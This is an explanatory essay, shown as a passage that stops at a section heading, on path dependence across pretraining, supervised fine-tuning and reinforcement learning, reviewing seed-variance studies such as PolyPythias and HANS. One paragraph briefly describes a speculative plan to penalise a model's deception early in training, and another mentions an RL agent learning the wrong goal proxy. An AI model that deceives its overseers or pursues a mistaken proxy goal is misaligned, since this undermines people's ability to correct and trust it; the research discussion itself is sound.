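# Path dependence in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

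## What path dependence is and why training stages might differ in it

A language model's weights start as random numbers, and training changes them in many small steps until the model can continue a text, follow an instruction or solve a problem. Two training runs can differ because developers shuffle the data differently, start from different random weights, or change a setting partway through. Training is path dependent to the extent that details like these, and especially the early course of a run, affect how the final model behaves. Two models can get the same score on every test their developers gave them and still respond differently to a kind of request that was absent from their training.

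Developers build such models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate a much smaller set of example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Since about 2022, some people who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) have suspected that RL is more path dependent than the other two stages. The suspicion is plausible, but it began in forum comments rather than experiments, so it needs to be stated more precisely before anyone can test it against evidence.

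### The definition, and why alignment researchers care

Path dependence is the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to "the details of the training process and training dynamics". This is the usual definition in alignment research, and it comes from *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. These biases matter because many different networks usually fit the same training examples equally well but behave differently on inputs unlike those examples (out-of-distribution inputs).

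Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes. With maximum path dependence, the network's early circuits (groups of connected units that each do one job) vary from run to run and persist into the final model, where they still do the same parts of the task. Predicting which of two final models is more likely then requires reasoning through the order in which the network learns things. With minimum path dependence, runs produce similar final models regardless of that order, powerful late circuits replace cruder early ones, and a static rule such as "the simplest network that fits the data" might be enough to predict the result. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth.

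They also list mechanisms that could produce high or low path dependence. Path dependence could be high because an early feature can do a job so well that no error signal remains for building an alternative. Some features also need many steps in series, none of them useful alone, so a network may have trouble ever learning them. Path dependence could be low because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later changes to a solution that generalises, possibly wiping out the early circuits. A very large network may also have so many low-error routes between seemingly different solutions that it doesn't get stuck in any of them. These mechanisms are all internal to the network, whereas the later argument about training stages depends on who produces the training data.

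Path dependence matters in practice because it affects whether the results of early checks and interventions last. Suppose a laboratory can check a half-trained model for honesty but cannot reliably check the finished, more capable one. The early result has a good chance of still holding at the end of training if path dependence is high, but a late reorganisation of the model can invalidate it if path dependence is low. Similarly, a little human feedback or a few adversarial examples early in training might influence the rest of the run, or might make only a superficial change that later training erases.

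High path dependence, however, makes results less consistent between laboratories. If small differences in procedure change the outcome, a second laboratory that follows a training recipe loosely may get a model with the same abilities but different goals. Hebbar and Hubinger thought alignment was likely to be more sensitive to such differences than capability. They added that a close coupling between the two would help, because a careless copy would then lose capability too, which someone would presumably notice.

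### What each stage learns from

| Stage | Training data | Who produces it | What an update rewards | What the seed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge body of text, most of it read once or a few times | Mostly people, partly earlier models, before the run | A higher probability for the actual next token | Initial weights and the order of the text |
| SFT | A small set of example responses, often read several times | Human writers or another model, before the run | A higher probability for the example response | Order of the examples, and the weights of any newly added parts |
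| RL | Responses to a set of prompts, with a score for each | The model itself, during the run | A higher probability for responses that score above the policy's current average | Order of the prompts and the sampled responses; for an agent that starts from scratch, also the initial weights |

Pretraining and SFT use the same formula for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. For a text x followed by the token y (a word or a piece of one), the loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to y. The update changes the weights to raise that probability. SFT usually counts only the tokens of the example response, but its target tokens are fixed in advance, as they are in pretraining. What the model would have written by itself does not affect which examples it gets next.

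Language models now partly shape the pretraining corpus. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how a current model can pass its behaviour to a future one through synthetic data or ordinary pretraining text, without anyone choosing this, and calls the effect "direct inertia". This feedback loop runs from one generation of models to the next, but a model's outputs don't alter its own corpus while it trains.

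In RL, the model trains on responses it samples itself instead of a fixed target. The post *Models don't get reward*, also on LessWrong, describes the basic loop. The model takes a series of actions, a reward function scores them, and gradient descent makes small changes to the weights so that good actions become more likely in the next round and bad ones less likely. For a language model, the actions are the tokens of a response. The score comes from a model of human preferences in RL from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, in RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

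Written as gradients, SFT and RL look surprisingly similar. SFT follows

∇ log p(y* | x),

where y* is an example response that somebody fixed in advance. RL in its simplest form follows

A(y) ∇ log p(y | x),

where y is a response that the model has just sampled and A(y) is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Set A to 1 and put y* in place of y, and the second formula turns into the first. The catch is that y comes from the current policy, the set of probabilities with which the model chooses its outputs, and so does the average that A measures against. Each update therefore changes the data for the next update. Researchers call this kind of training on-policy.

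In reinforcement learning, a response that the policy never samples gets no advantage estimate, so no update directly reinforces it, however good it is. Updates on other responses can still make it more likely, because all responses depend on the same weights. This can lead to lock-in, in which a behaviour that happens to appear early stays more common than the alternatives because the model samples it, and so reinforces it, more often.

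Changing a run's seed, the number that fixes its random choices, disturbs training differently at each stage. In pretraining, a new seed replaces the entire starting network. In SFT, all runs normally start from the same pretrained weights, so a new seed does little more than reshuffle the examples, and one would expect the results to agree more for that reason alone. In RL on a language model, the starting weights are also shared, but the seed determines which responses the model samples in the first round, and those responses are the training data. A raw comparison of how much runs differ at each stage therefore reflects both the size of the initial disturbance and what training then does to it.

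A fixed seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable run, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order, which produces tiny rounding differences. Whether these differences stay tiny depends on how path dependent the training is.

### Three things to measure

Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence into eight aspects, ranging from variance across runs to the survival of individual circuits. They guess that these are correlated, perhaps because of a "general factor", but say they have no proof. Three properties matter most for comparing training stages, and an experimenter can measure all three from behaviour alone.

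Run-to-run variance is how much final models differ when only the seed changes. One way to measure it is to train ten models from different seeds and compare their scores on the same questions. Some of the variation in scores is noise from the test itself. A model that randomly samples its answers and gets 70 percent right on average can easily score several points higher or lower when a 100-question test is repeated. The experimenter has to know how much one model's score varies between repeated tests before reading much into a difference between two models.

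To test sensitivity to early changes, an experimenter alters something in the first part of the run, restores the normal procedure, and compares the finished models with untouched controls. A change that stayed in place until the end would just be a different training objective. A looser variant compares whole learning paths. In the conference talk *Same features, different encodings*, researchers induced both grokking and steady learning on each of three simple tasks (recognising phases of the Ising model from physics, modular addition, and classifying handwritten digits from MNIST). The title suggests that whether the path matters may depend on the level at which one compares the networks, since two networks can pick out the same features and still encode them differently.

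The third property is how well a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from the middle of the run, predicts the final model. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of an RL agent that ends up with the wrong proxy for its goal in half of its runs. The question is whether an observer could pause a run early and tell which way it will go. This matters only where runs differ. If ten runs all finish alike, a checkpoint that resembles its run's final model doesn't show that the path mattered, because any of the other nine runs would have predicted that model equally well.

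Differences between runs and consistency over time need not occur together. Runs may end differently even though their outcomes can't be predicted midway through training, if whatever decides the outcome happens late. A diagram in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* shows two features that look stable for most of training until a third component arises and destroys both. A safety property that depended on one of those features would disappear near the end of training. Using a single scale from low to high path dependence means assuming that more consistency over time comes with less consistency between runs. Hebbar and Hubinger did not claim to know whether that holds.

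An exchange in the comments under the post shows how much two of the measures can differ. One commenter was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. A second was willing to take the other side and pointed to an online demonstration with a very small network, two layers deep and 500 units wide, that classifies toy data. Adding an L1 regulariser, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights that pushes many of them towards zero, changes the boundary the network learns between the classes. The commenter switched the regulariser on for about 100 steps and then off, and the resulting boundary persisted for at least 5,000 steps of ordinary training.

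The same commenter then generalised the argument. If all but one in 10^15 random starting points lead to the same final state, reruns of the training will in practice always agree. Yet picking out a one-in-10^15 outcome takes only about 50 bits of selection (log₂(10^15) ≈ 49.8), and a simple change, such as 100 steps with a regulariser, may well supply that much. So run-to-run variance can be practically zero even when training is highly sensitive to early changes.

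In reply, the other side conceded nearly all of this. They agreed that someone could very probably push the network into a different final state on purpose, but they did not think this made the process path dependent, because across the runs it ordinarily produces "the path basically does not matter". The two sides agreed on the facts but used the term differently. In the narrow sense, training is path dependent if its ordinary randomness changes the outcome, while in the broad sense it is enough that some simple early change would do so, even one that chance would never produce.

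The demonstration is weak evidence because it covers only one toy problem, nobody measured the odds of 10^15 to one, and the result might change with more than 5,000 training steps. The persistence also has a fairly mundane explanation. Once the network classifies all its training points correctly and with confidence, the loss is close to zero, so further training barely moves the boundary. But that explanation applies to larger networks too whenever the training data leave some behaviour undetermined, so the logical point still holds.

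A developer who wants to know whether rerunning the same recipe could go wrong by accident needs the narrow reading. The broad reading is more useful to someone who hopes to shape a model early, or who has to compare two laboratories with slightly different recipes. The definition at the top covers both because it refers to the details of the training process, so a claim that some stage has "low path dependence" is incomplete without a measure and an account of what is being compared. Another commenter in the same thread suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours, which the definition allows.

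### Where the claim about stages comes from

Hebbar and Hubinger write of a "world" with high or low path dependence, as though one answer might hold for machine learning in general. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student working on RL at University College London, objected in the comments that it was more likely that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not. He cited almost any RL paper in which different seeds give quite different results. He also pointed out that two runs behaving differently on one input are enough to show some path dependence, whereas ruling it out requires establishing that two models are equivalent on practically every input. Kirk knew of no existing training process for which anyone had done that. Hubinger agreed that path dependence probably varies between processes, and thought developers should treat the choice of process as a way to intervene.

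Neel Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, counted one finding from language-model training as evidence against path dependence. Models of many sizes abruptly form induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they consistently do so at around the same point in training. He also noted from experience that the timing is very sensitive to how the model encodes the positions of words. Development may therefore be fairly uniform in pretraining, while results in RL are scattered. This is weak evidence that the stages differ, because the RL papers of the time mostly studied agents that learned games or movement from scratch, and the pretraining and RL work used different measures.

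Another commenter on the post, unnamed in the archived discussion, gave a reason to expect the contrast. This commenter expected the main source of path dependence that matters for safety to be the causal influence of a model's behaviour on its own training data or supervision. That influence is present by default in RL and in active learning, where the learner helps choose which examples get labelled. It is normally absent in the pretraining of models like GPT, which is "teacher-forced", meaning that at every position the model sees the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have predicted. The commenter added that chain-of-thought methods, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning, seemed about to introduce this influence even in GPT-style models, through the reasoning traces they produce.

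An unnamed commenter on *Models don't get reward* made the most direct comparison between kinds of learning. The commenter thought supervised learning has low path dependence because its gradients are exact and because, in a space with so many dimensions, some direction always leads out of a basin (a region of weights from which training tends to reach the same solution). They thought RL has high path dependence because its updates influence future training data, which creates attractors. They were less sure of the claim about RL and called the whole view a personal feeling. They also suggested, half-seriously, deliberately giving a language model influence over its future data to increase path dependence and get the attractors one wants.

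The discussion around that comment shows why the answer appealed to people concerned with alignment. An earlier participant had noted that the data in RL shift as the agent changes, and had proposed training values before competence, while warning that the idea was speculative. Trainers would penalise deception early, while the model is still bad at it, in the hope of permanently moving it out of any deceptive basin. The plan needs high path dependence, because otherwise the effect of the early training will not last. One practical objection was that a very early language model writes gibberish, which gives a human judge little basis for preferring one output to another.

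The argument for low path dependence in supervised learning supports, at most, low variance between runs, and leaves open whether training is sensitive to early changes. The argument is right that supervised learning has "exact gradients" by contrast with RL. Given a batch of examples, the developer can compute how the loss changes with each weight, whereas in RL the effect of the weights on expected reward has to be estimated from samples. But a network can have a way out of a basin without anything pushing it along that path. The L1 demonstration was itself supervised learning, with simple data and a wide network, conditions that the commenter who offered it chose as the most favourable to path independence.

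The two explanations in the comments also rely on different distinctions. One is between supervised learning and RL, and the other is between training where the model influences its data and training where it doesn't. These usually coincide, but developers can fine-tune a model on its own fresh outputs or run RL updates on old ones. "Supervised learning" also covers both pretraining, which starts from random weights and uses a vast corpus, and SFT, which starts from a pretrained model and uses much less data.

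### The claim as a prediction

The claim that RL is more path dependent than pretraining or SFT can be tested by starting several runs from the same model, giving them comparable tasks and amounts of training, and disturbing them by comparable amounts. If the claim is right, the final models should differ more in behaviour after RL than after pretraining or SFT, and an early push should have a larger lasting effect. Once the runs have begun to separate, it should also be easier to predict from a checkpoint which way a run will end in RL than in the other two stages. Pretraining fits this design only if the experimenter branches the runs from a shared checkpoint, because otherwise the seed also changes the starting network.

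Several results would count against the claim. Repeated SFT runs might vary as much as RL runs on out-of-distribution tests, even when their in-distribution scores are nearly identical. RL runs from one starting model might keep converging on the same behaviour, for instance because that model already favours it strongly. Or an experimenter might bias the first few rounds of RL towards one of two equally rewarded behaviours and find that the bias fades once the intervention stops. Any of these would weaken the claim more than differently shaped learning curves would, because runs can progress differently and still end with the same behaviour.

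If RL is more path-dependent because the model learns from data it generates itself, the extra path dependence should depend on where the data comes from rather than on the training stage. Experiments can test this by separating the two, for example by varying the seeds at two stages or freezing the responses an RL run learns from. Under this explanation, RL on a frozen set of responses should behave more like SFT, and SFT on a model's own fresh outputs should behave more like RL. If freezing the data changes nothing, the feedback loop between the model and its data is the wrong explanation, even if RL is the more path-dependent stage.

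## Pretraining on a fixed corpus

Pretraining is a useful baseline because it lacks the feedback loop that might make RL path dependent. There is also a fairly simple argument that repeated pretraining runs should produce similar models, and several groups have now trained the same model enough times to test this.

### Why repeated runs should agree

Two runs with different seeds train on the same documents in a different order. A model's early mistakes don't change which documents it trains on, so they can't produce data that reinforces them. For example, a model that initially assigns too high a probability to a common word doesn't receive more text containing that word as a result.

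Every token also corrects the model, whatever the model currently predicts. Let z_k be the score that the network gives to a candidate token k before it converts the scores into probabilities, and let y be the token that actually comes next. The derivative of the loss −log p(y | x) with respect to z_k is

p(k | x) − 1 if k = y, and p(k | x) for every other k.

A training step pushes up the score of the true token in proportion to 1 − p(y | x). If the model gave that token a probability of only 0.001, the push is 0.999, almost the maximum.

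Finally, for each context there is only one best prediction. Suppose that after some phrase the next word is "mat" 60 percent of the time and "floor" 40 percent of the time. Write q for these true frequencies and p for the model's probabilities. The average loss, or cross-entropy, is

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where H(q) is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when the two are equal. A model that predicts 60/40 has an average loss of 0.67 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), one that predicts 90/10 has 0.98, and one that predicts 10/90 has 1.42. No other split does as well as 60/40. It follows, as Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, point out, that language models which fitted the source of their data perfectly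 would all be the same distribution.

Real models fall short of a perfect fit, and the size of the shortfall limits how much two of them can disagree. If a model's average loss is ε nats above the minimum, Pinsker's inequality implies that, on average, at most √(ε/2) of its probability is on the wrong tokens. Two models with excess losses ε₁ and ε₂ can therefore differ by at most √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) on average. Two models that are each within 0.02 nats of the minimum could still put as much as a fifth of their probability on different tokens. Because this limit shrinks only with the square root of the excess loss, runs should agree in loss well before they agree in what they predict.

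### What the argument leaves open

The argument is about predictions, and many sets of weights produce the same ones. Reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the network's output, so we have no reason to expect two runs to store a feature in the same place.

Rare contexts are a more serious gap. Most passages of more than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so the data contain one next token for each, not a set of frequencies. Memorising that token would give the lowest training loss, but a model that reads most of its text once can't do this and has to guess from contexts it treats as similar. Which ones it treats as similar depends on its inductive biases and perhaps on the random seed.

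The loss also contains no term for text outside the corpus, so it leaves out-of-distribution behaviour undetermined.

Real runs also don't reach the end point that the argument describes. Developers usually stop when the compute budget runs out, while the loss is still falling. Even a much longer run might not get there, because cross-entropy can have many local minima as a function of the weights, even though it has a single minimum as a function of the predicted probabilities.

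### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tests how much training runs agree in practice. It uses five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The study adds nine training runs for each size, making fifty with the originals, and each run has 154 saved checkpoints. Each run used the Pile, a collection of English documents of about 300 billion tokens, and lasted 143,000 steps. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

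For a given model size, final accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, apart from two runs. Models of all sizes began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, close to when earlier work had found induction heads. This fits Nanda's observation that the timing of induction heads is regular. The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic properties such as parts of speech, names and sentiment from the models' internal activations. The probes' performance rose along similar curves across seeds, and the curves for different model sizes were almost parallel, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

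The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always choose the same option and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because all the models first settled on the same wrong default answer. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there through another 130,000 steps of training on the same corpus. On a test with four options and a chance agreement of 25 percent, a κ of 0.5 means that two models pick the same option on 62.5 percent of the questions. Over those 130,000 steps, each model's answers became steadily more like its own final answers, so the runs were settling on different answers.

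This is evidence of mild path dependence at the level of single answers. The models are small and often give two options nearly equal probability, so a tiny difference decides which one they pick. The learning rate (the size of each training step) also shrank over the run, which would have made the answers settle anyway. Results on tests of gender bias also varied a good deal between seeds. The researchers attributed this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models, which is plausible, but they didn't verify it.

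The two exceptional runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Of the fifty runs, only these two had a final accuracy on a task more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and only these two had sudden spikes in training loss. To find when they began to deviate, the researchers described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five recurring states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. Both outliers entered the third state too early, never made the normal transition to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier ones. This deviation appeared in the weights long before test scores dropped.

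Even so, the method gave little early warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy. With complete runs, the time spent in each state explained 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy at 410M but only 3 percent at 160M, where no run had failed. The 410M figure comes from ten runs, two of them extreme, so it mostly shows that the method can identify the two failures. In both, the optimisation broke down in a way that a developer could see in the loss curve. These failures are little evidence of whether two healthy runs can fit the text equally well and still behave differently.

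### How far apart the predictions are

A multiple-choice score records only which option came out on top. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full predicted distributions of the same Pythia models, using five of the ten seeds at each size. For two seeds θ and θ′ and a context x, they computed

KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′) = Σ_s p_θ(s | x) log [p_θ(s | x) / p_θ′(s | x)],

where the sum is over all possible next tokens s. They averaged this over pairs of seeds and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens from held-out Pile text. The difference between seeds went through four phases.

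| Phase | Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Nearly constant | Almost the same probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | About 16 to 256 | Falls steeply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | About 256 to 2,000 | Rises steeply | The first predictions that depend on context |
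| Slow reconvergence | About 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly in larger models, roughly flat in the smallest | Increasingly accurate use of context, including patterns from earlier in the text |

During the third phase, the loss falls in every run as its predictions get closer to the true distribution, but the predictions of different runs become less alike. This is probably because every run can quickly learn the same simple token frequencies, whereas a model can start using context in many different ways, each of them incomplete.

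The larger models then became more similar again across seeds, and the larger they were, the faster this happened. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started, even though they now predicted text far better. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. One possible explanation is that a very small network can't store every regularity in the corpus, and different seeds leave it with different subsets. The result for the largest size may be understated, because the five seeds include seed 3, which at 410M is one of the two failed runs.

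The remaining differences between seeds were largest where the corpus gives the least evidence. Predictions were similar across seeds for frequent tokens and for function words such as determiners and pronouns. They differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they ended further apart than before training, even though the loss on these tokens fell almost steadily in each run. A test on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences showed broadly the same phases, and the later phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, a set of repeated runs of an older kind of language model.

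The exact boundaries between phases should be read with some caution, because Pythia's learning rate rises at the start of training and peaks at around step 2,000, when the runs stop diverging and start to reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this warm-up may have influenced the early phases. It can't easily explain the late difference between large and small models, which appears long after the warm-up ends.

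### Steady losses and unsteady scores

Somewhat larger models show the same gap between loss and behaviour. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a standard 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds, on 100 billion tokens each time, to find out how large a difference between architectures had to be before it meant anything.

Accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, by up to 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and by 1 to 3 on similar tests. It varied more on tests that require a model to generate an answer, by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both test retrieving information from a document. Large variation remained when Allen-Zhu fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights, so data order can't be the only cause. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was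 relatively stable, as was accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation.

The smaller swings are about what one would expect from models that are equally good but disagree on individual questions. If exactly one of two such models is right on 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, their scores will typically differ by about √200/1,000, or 1.4 points, by chance alone. The best and worst of eight such models will be about 3 points apart, so a difference of that size doesn't mean that one seed produced a better model. A swing of 9 points would be too large to explain this way unless the test were much shorter, so the seed probably does affect how well a model learns to retrieve from a document.

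Allen-Zhu's explanation is that many skills are close to the threshold of emerging at this scale. All the models scored near chance on even a simple two-step question, which asked for one person's birth year given that someone else was born in the same year. If a corpus contains easy and hard examples of a skill but few in between, luck may largely determine whether a run learns the hard version. Allen-Zhu reports that such skills emerge earlier and more consistently on synthetic tasks with a controlled range of difficulty.

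Newer runs with 3 billion parameters appear to vary less between seeds, partly because of how the results are reported. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 3B model trained with three seeds on 21 billion tokens, mostly web text. Averaged over four groups of tests (ten tests in all), the three runs scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, they scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3. They scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5 on the part of BLiMP that covers words such as "any" and "ever", which are normally acceptable only in certain contexts, for example after a negation.

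Some of the variation in BLiMP grammar scores comes from fluctuation between checkpoints within a run, so Yamaguchi and colleagues average every score over six late checkpoints. When they used only the last checkpoint to estimate the effect of a change in training, the estimate for BLiMP differed in sign from the six-checkpoint estimate in six of twelve comparisons. The sign never differed for the average over all ten tests. The 1.6-point gap on BLiMP between the three seeds may therefore reflect little lasting difference between the runs.

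### Changing the first few hundred steps

Those 3B runs come from research on pre-pretraining, which tests the second kind of path dependence, sensitivity to early changes. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. A typical artificial language consists of many types of brackets, and every opened bracket has to be closed later. The method became popular after a 2025 study found that a 1B model needed 33 percent fewer tokens to reach a given loss, though this figure came from a single run.

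In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the idea with six European languages, four bracket languages, two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and three model sizes, using three seeds per setup. Each model trained for 500 steps on brackets and then 10,000 steps on natural text (about 655 million tokens). They counted how many tokens earlier or later each one reached the same loss as a model trained without the bracket phase.

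The smallest models were trained in 48 setups with three seeds each. All three seeds gained in 20 setups, all three lost in 6, and the seeds disagreed in the other 22. If each run had been equally likely to gain or lose, all three seeds would have agreed in only about 12 setups. They agreed in 26, so the results aren't pure noise. English gained consistently in 7 of its 8 setups, and one combination of tokenizer and bracket language helped in all six languages. In a setup where the seeds disagreed, though, a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss.

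The measure makes the instability look larger than it is. Loss falls slowly near the end of training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large number of tokens. Two runs can therefore have opposite "gains" and almost the same loss. The models were also heavily undertrained, on roughly 0.7 to 2.6 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb is at least 20. Riazhskykh and colleagues argue that more training would hardly have changed which model was ahead, because the loss curves were flat by the end, but they didn't train the models longer to check.

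Yamaguchi and colleagues used larger models, more text and batches sixteen times as large, which makes each update less noisy. Their three 3B seeds gained about 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on the average of the ten tests. The advantage persisted in single longer runs to 100 billion tokens, at 1.2 points on one corpus and 1.6 on another. The extra steps don't explain it, because 500 additional steps on ordinary text made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the bracket phase teaches a model to retrieve items from far back in a text. Their repeat runs cast some doubt on this, because the second seed's retrieval score got very slightly worse while its overall gain was as large as the first seed's.

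Their clearest evidence of sensitivity to early data comes from a task that made models worse, which was to copy a list of numbers without the duplicates. After 500 steps of this and 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, 3B models scored on average 7.2 points lower than models without the extra phase, and lower on all four corpora that the researchers tried. Changing the seed had moved the same average by half a point. So training varied very little from run to run but was still quite sensitive to an early change, as the commenter with the L1 regulariser had argued from a toy network. The researchers didn't repeat the copying task with other seeds, and they didn't extend those runs, so the damage might fade with much more training.

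### How far this carries to frontier models

In these studies, the more the training loss determines a quantity, the more closely that quantity tends to match across runs, even when the runs start from different random weights. The loss, the order in which abilities develop, the probabilities of common words and averages over many tests all come out nearly the same. Predictions for rare words, answers to single questions and scores on skills that a model has only partly learned vary more. None of these groups branched several runs from a shared checkpoint, which would have allowed a fairer comparison with SFT and RL.

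The evidence comes from small models. The repeated runs use models of up to 3 billion parameters, and KL divergence was measured only in models of up to 410 million. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention another group's ten 7B runs on 210 billion tokens, but the intermediate checkpoints from those runs are not public. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that developers now often pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens.

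Runs of the same recipe may agree more closely at frontier scale, because larger models reconverged faster and a lower excess loss leaves less room for predictions to differ. Allen-Zhu also reports that seed noise hid some differences between architectures at 1.3 billion parameters, but that these became clear in preliminary runs with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. However, the only failed runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest size, and frontier models also have half-learned skills, though harder ones. Two frontier runs of the same recipe would probably match closely in loss and broad averages if neither breaks down, but the evidence doesn't support expecting the same for a particular answer or a rarely used skill.

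We can conclude even less from this evidence about the behaviour that worries alignment researchers. Almost all of these tests measure language, knowledge and reasoning of the kind the corpus contains, where the cross-entropy argument is strongest. None checks whether two base models with the same loss would respond alike to situations their training text never covered.

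## Supervised fine-tuning on a small fixed dataset

The pretraining studies left open whether two models with the same loss behave alike on inputs unlike their training text. Several groups have tested this for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and found that the models sometimes behave very differently. This matters for the comparison with RL because SFT normally has no feedback loop that could explain the difference. Some newer methods are exceptions because they train a model on its own corrected answers, as *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does.

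### What separates runs and what keeps them together

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so each context still has one best prediction. But a few thousand examples cover little of the input the model will later receive, and many different rules fit all of them. Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. It could answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, or it could work out who did what to whom. The two rules agree on most ordinary pairs, but only the first answers yes when the pair is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

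Whichever rule a run learns first has an advantage. As in pretraining, an example changes the model less when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. Once word matching has raised that probability to 0.99 on nearly all the training pairs, each of those pairs has only a hundredth of the maximum effect. Only the few pairs on which word matching fails still favour the other rule. Hebbar and Hubinger listed this as one of the mechanisms for high path dependence.

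SFT runs are also short, so chance effects in the first hundred updates have little time to average out. A typical setup around 2020 made three passes over 3,669 examples in batches of 16, which takes about 690 updates, compared with 143,000 for the Pythia pretraining runs.

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model may learn the same rule even when their data is shuffled differently. A few hundred small updates don't move the weights far, and the pretrained network already has features that make some rules much easier to learn than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) shows how strong this influence can be. It measured how well a simple linear probe could read various relations (kinds of fact) from a model before fine-tuning. In all 11 models tested, this correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the fine-tuned model generalised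 on the same relations. Even the fine-tuned models' wrong answers tended to follow the probe. These correlations leave 15 to 25 percent of the variation unexplained, and the seed could account for some of it.

### A hundred runs with almost the same score

The best-known evidence that SFT runs can diverge comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

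On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. If the three labels are about equally common, that is a Cohen's κ of roughly 0.9. Pythia models pretrained from different seeds had a κ of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect higher agreement from models that share a starting point and have trained on the task itself.

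McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For all pairs in the HANS rows below, the second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model using the shortcut would answer that it does.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, same words in a different arrangement (whole category) | 5% | 55% | 28% |
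| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| HANS, second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, second sentence is a complete clause of the first | 3% | 24% | 13% |

Test noise can't explain the spread in the second row. If the models differed only by independent chance on each pair, their scores on a test of only 500 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, but the actual figure was 12. A general tendency to answer "does not follow" can't explain the spread either. Every model scored at least 93 percent on pairs with the same kind of word overlap where the second sentence does follow, so the better models were telling the two cases apart.

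The 100 runs mostly learned the same mistakes and differed mainly where two rules were in close competition. Nearly all the models failed on passive sentences, and they were fairly consistent in the other HANS categories. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that the network is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where it ends up. They expected even more variation if the pretraining were also repeated.

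This could count against the claim about RL, depending on how much RL runs from the same starting point vary on comparable tests.

### Failed runs and optimiser settings

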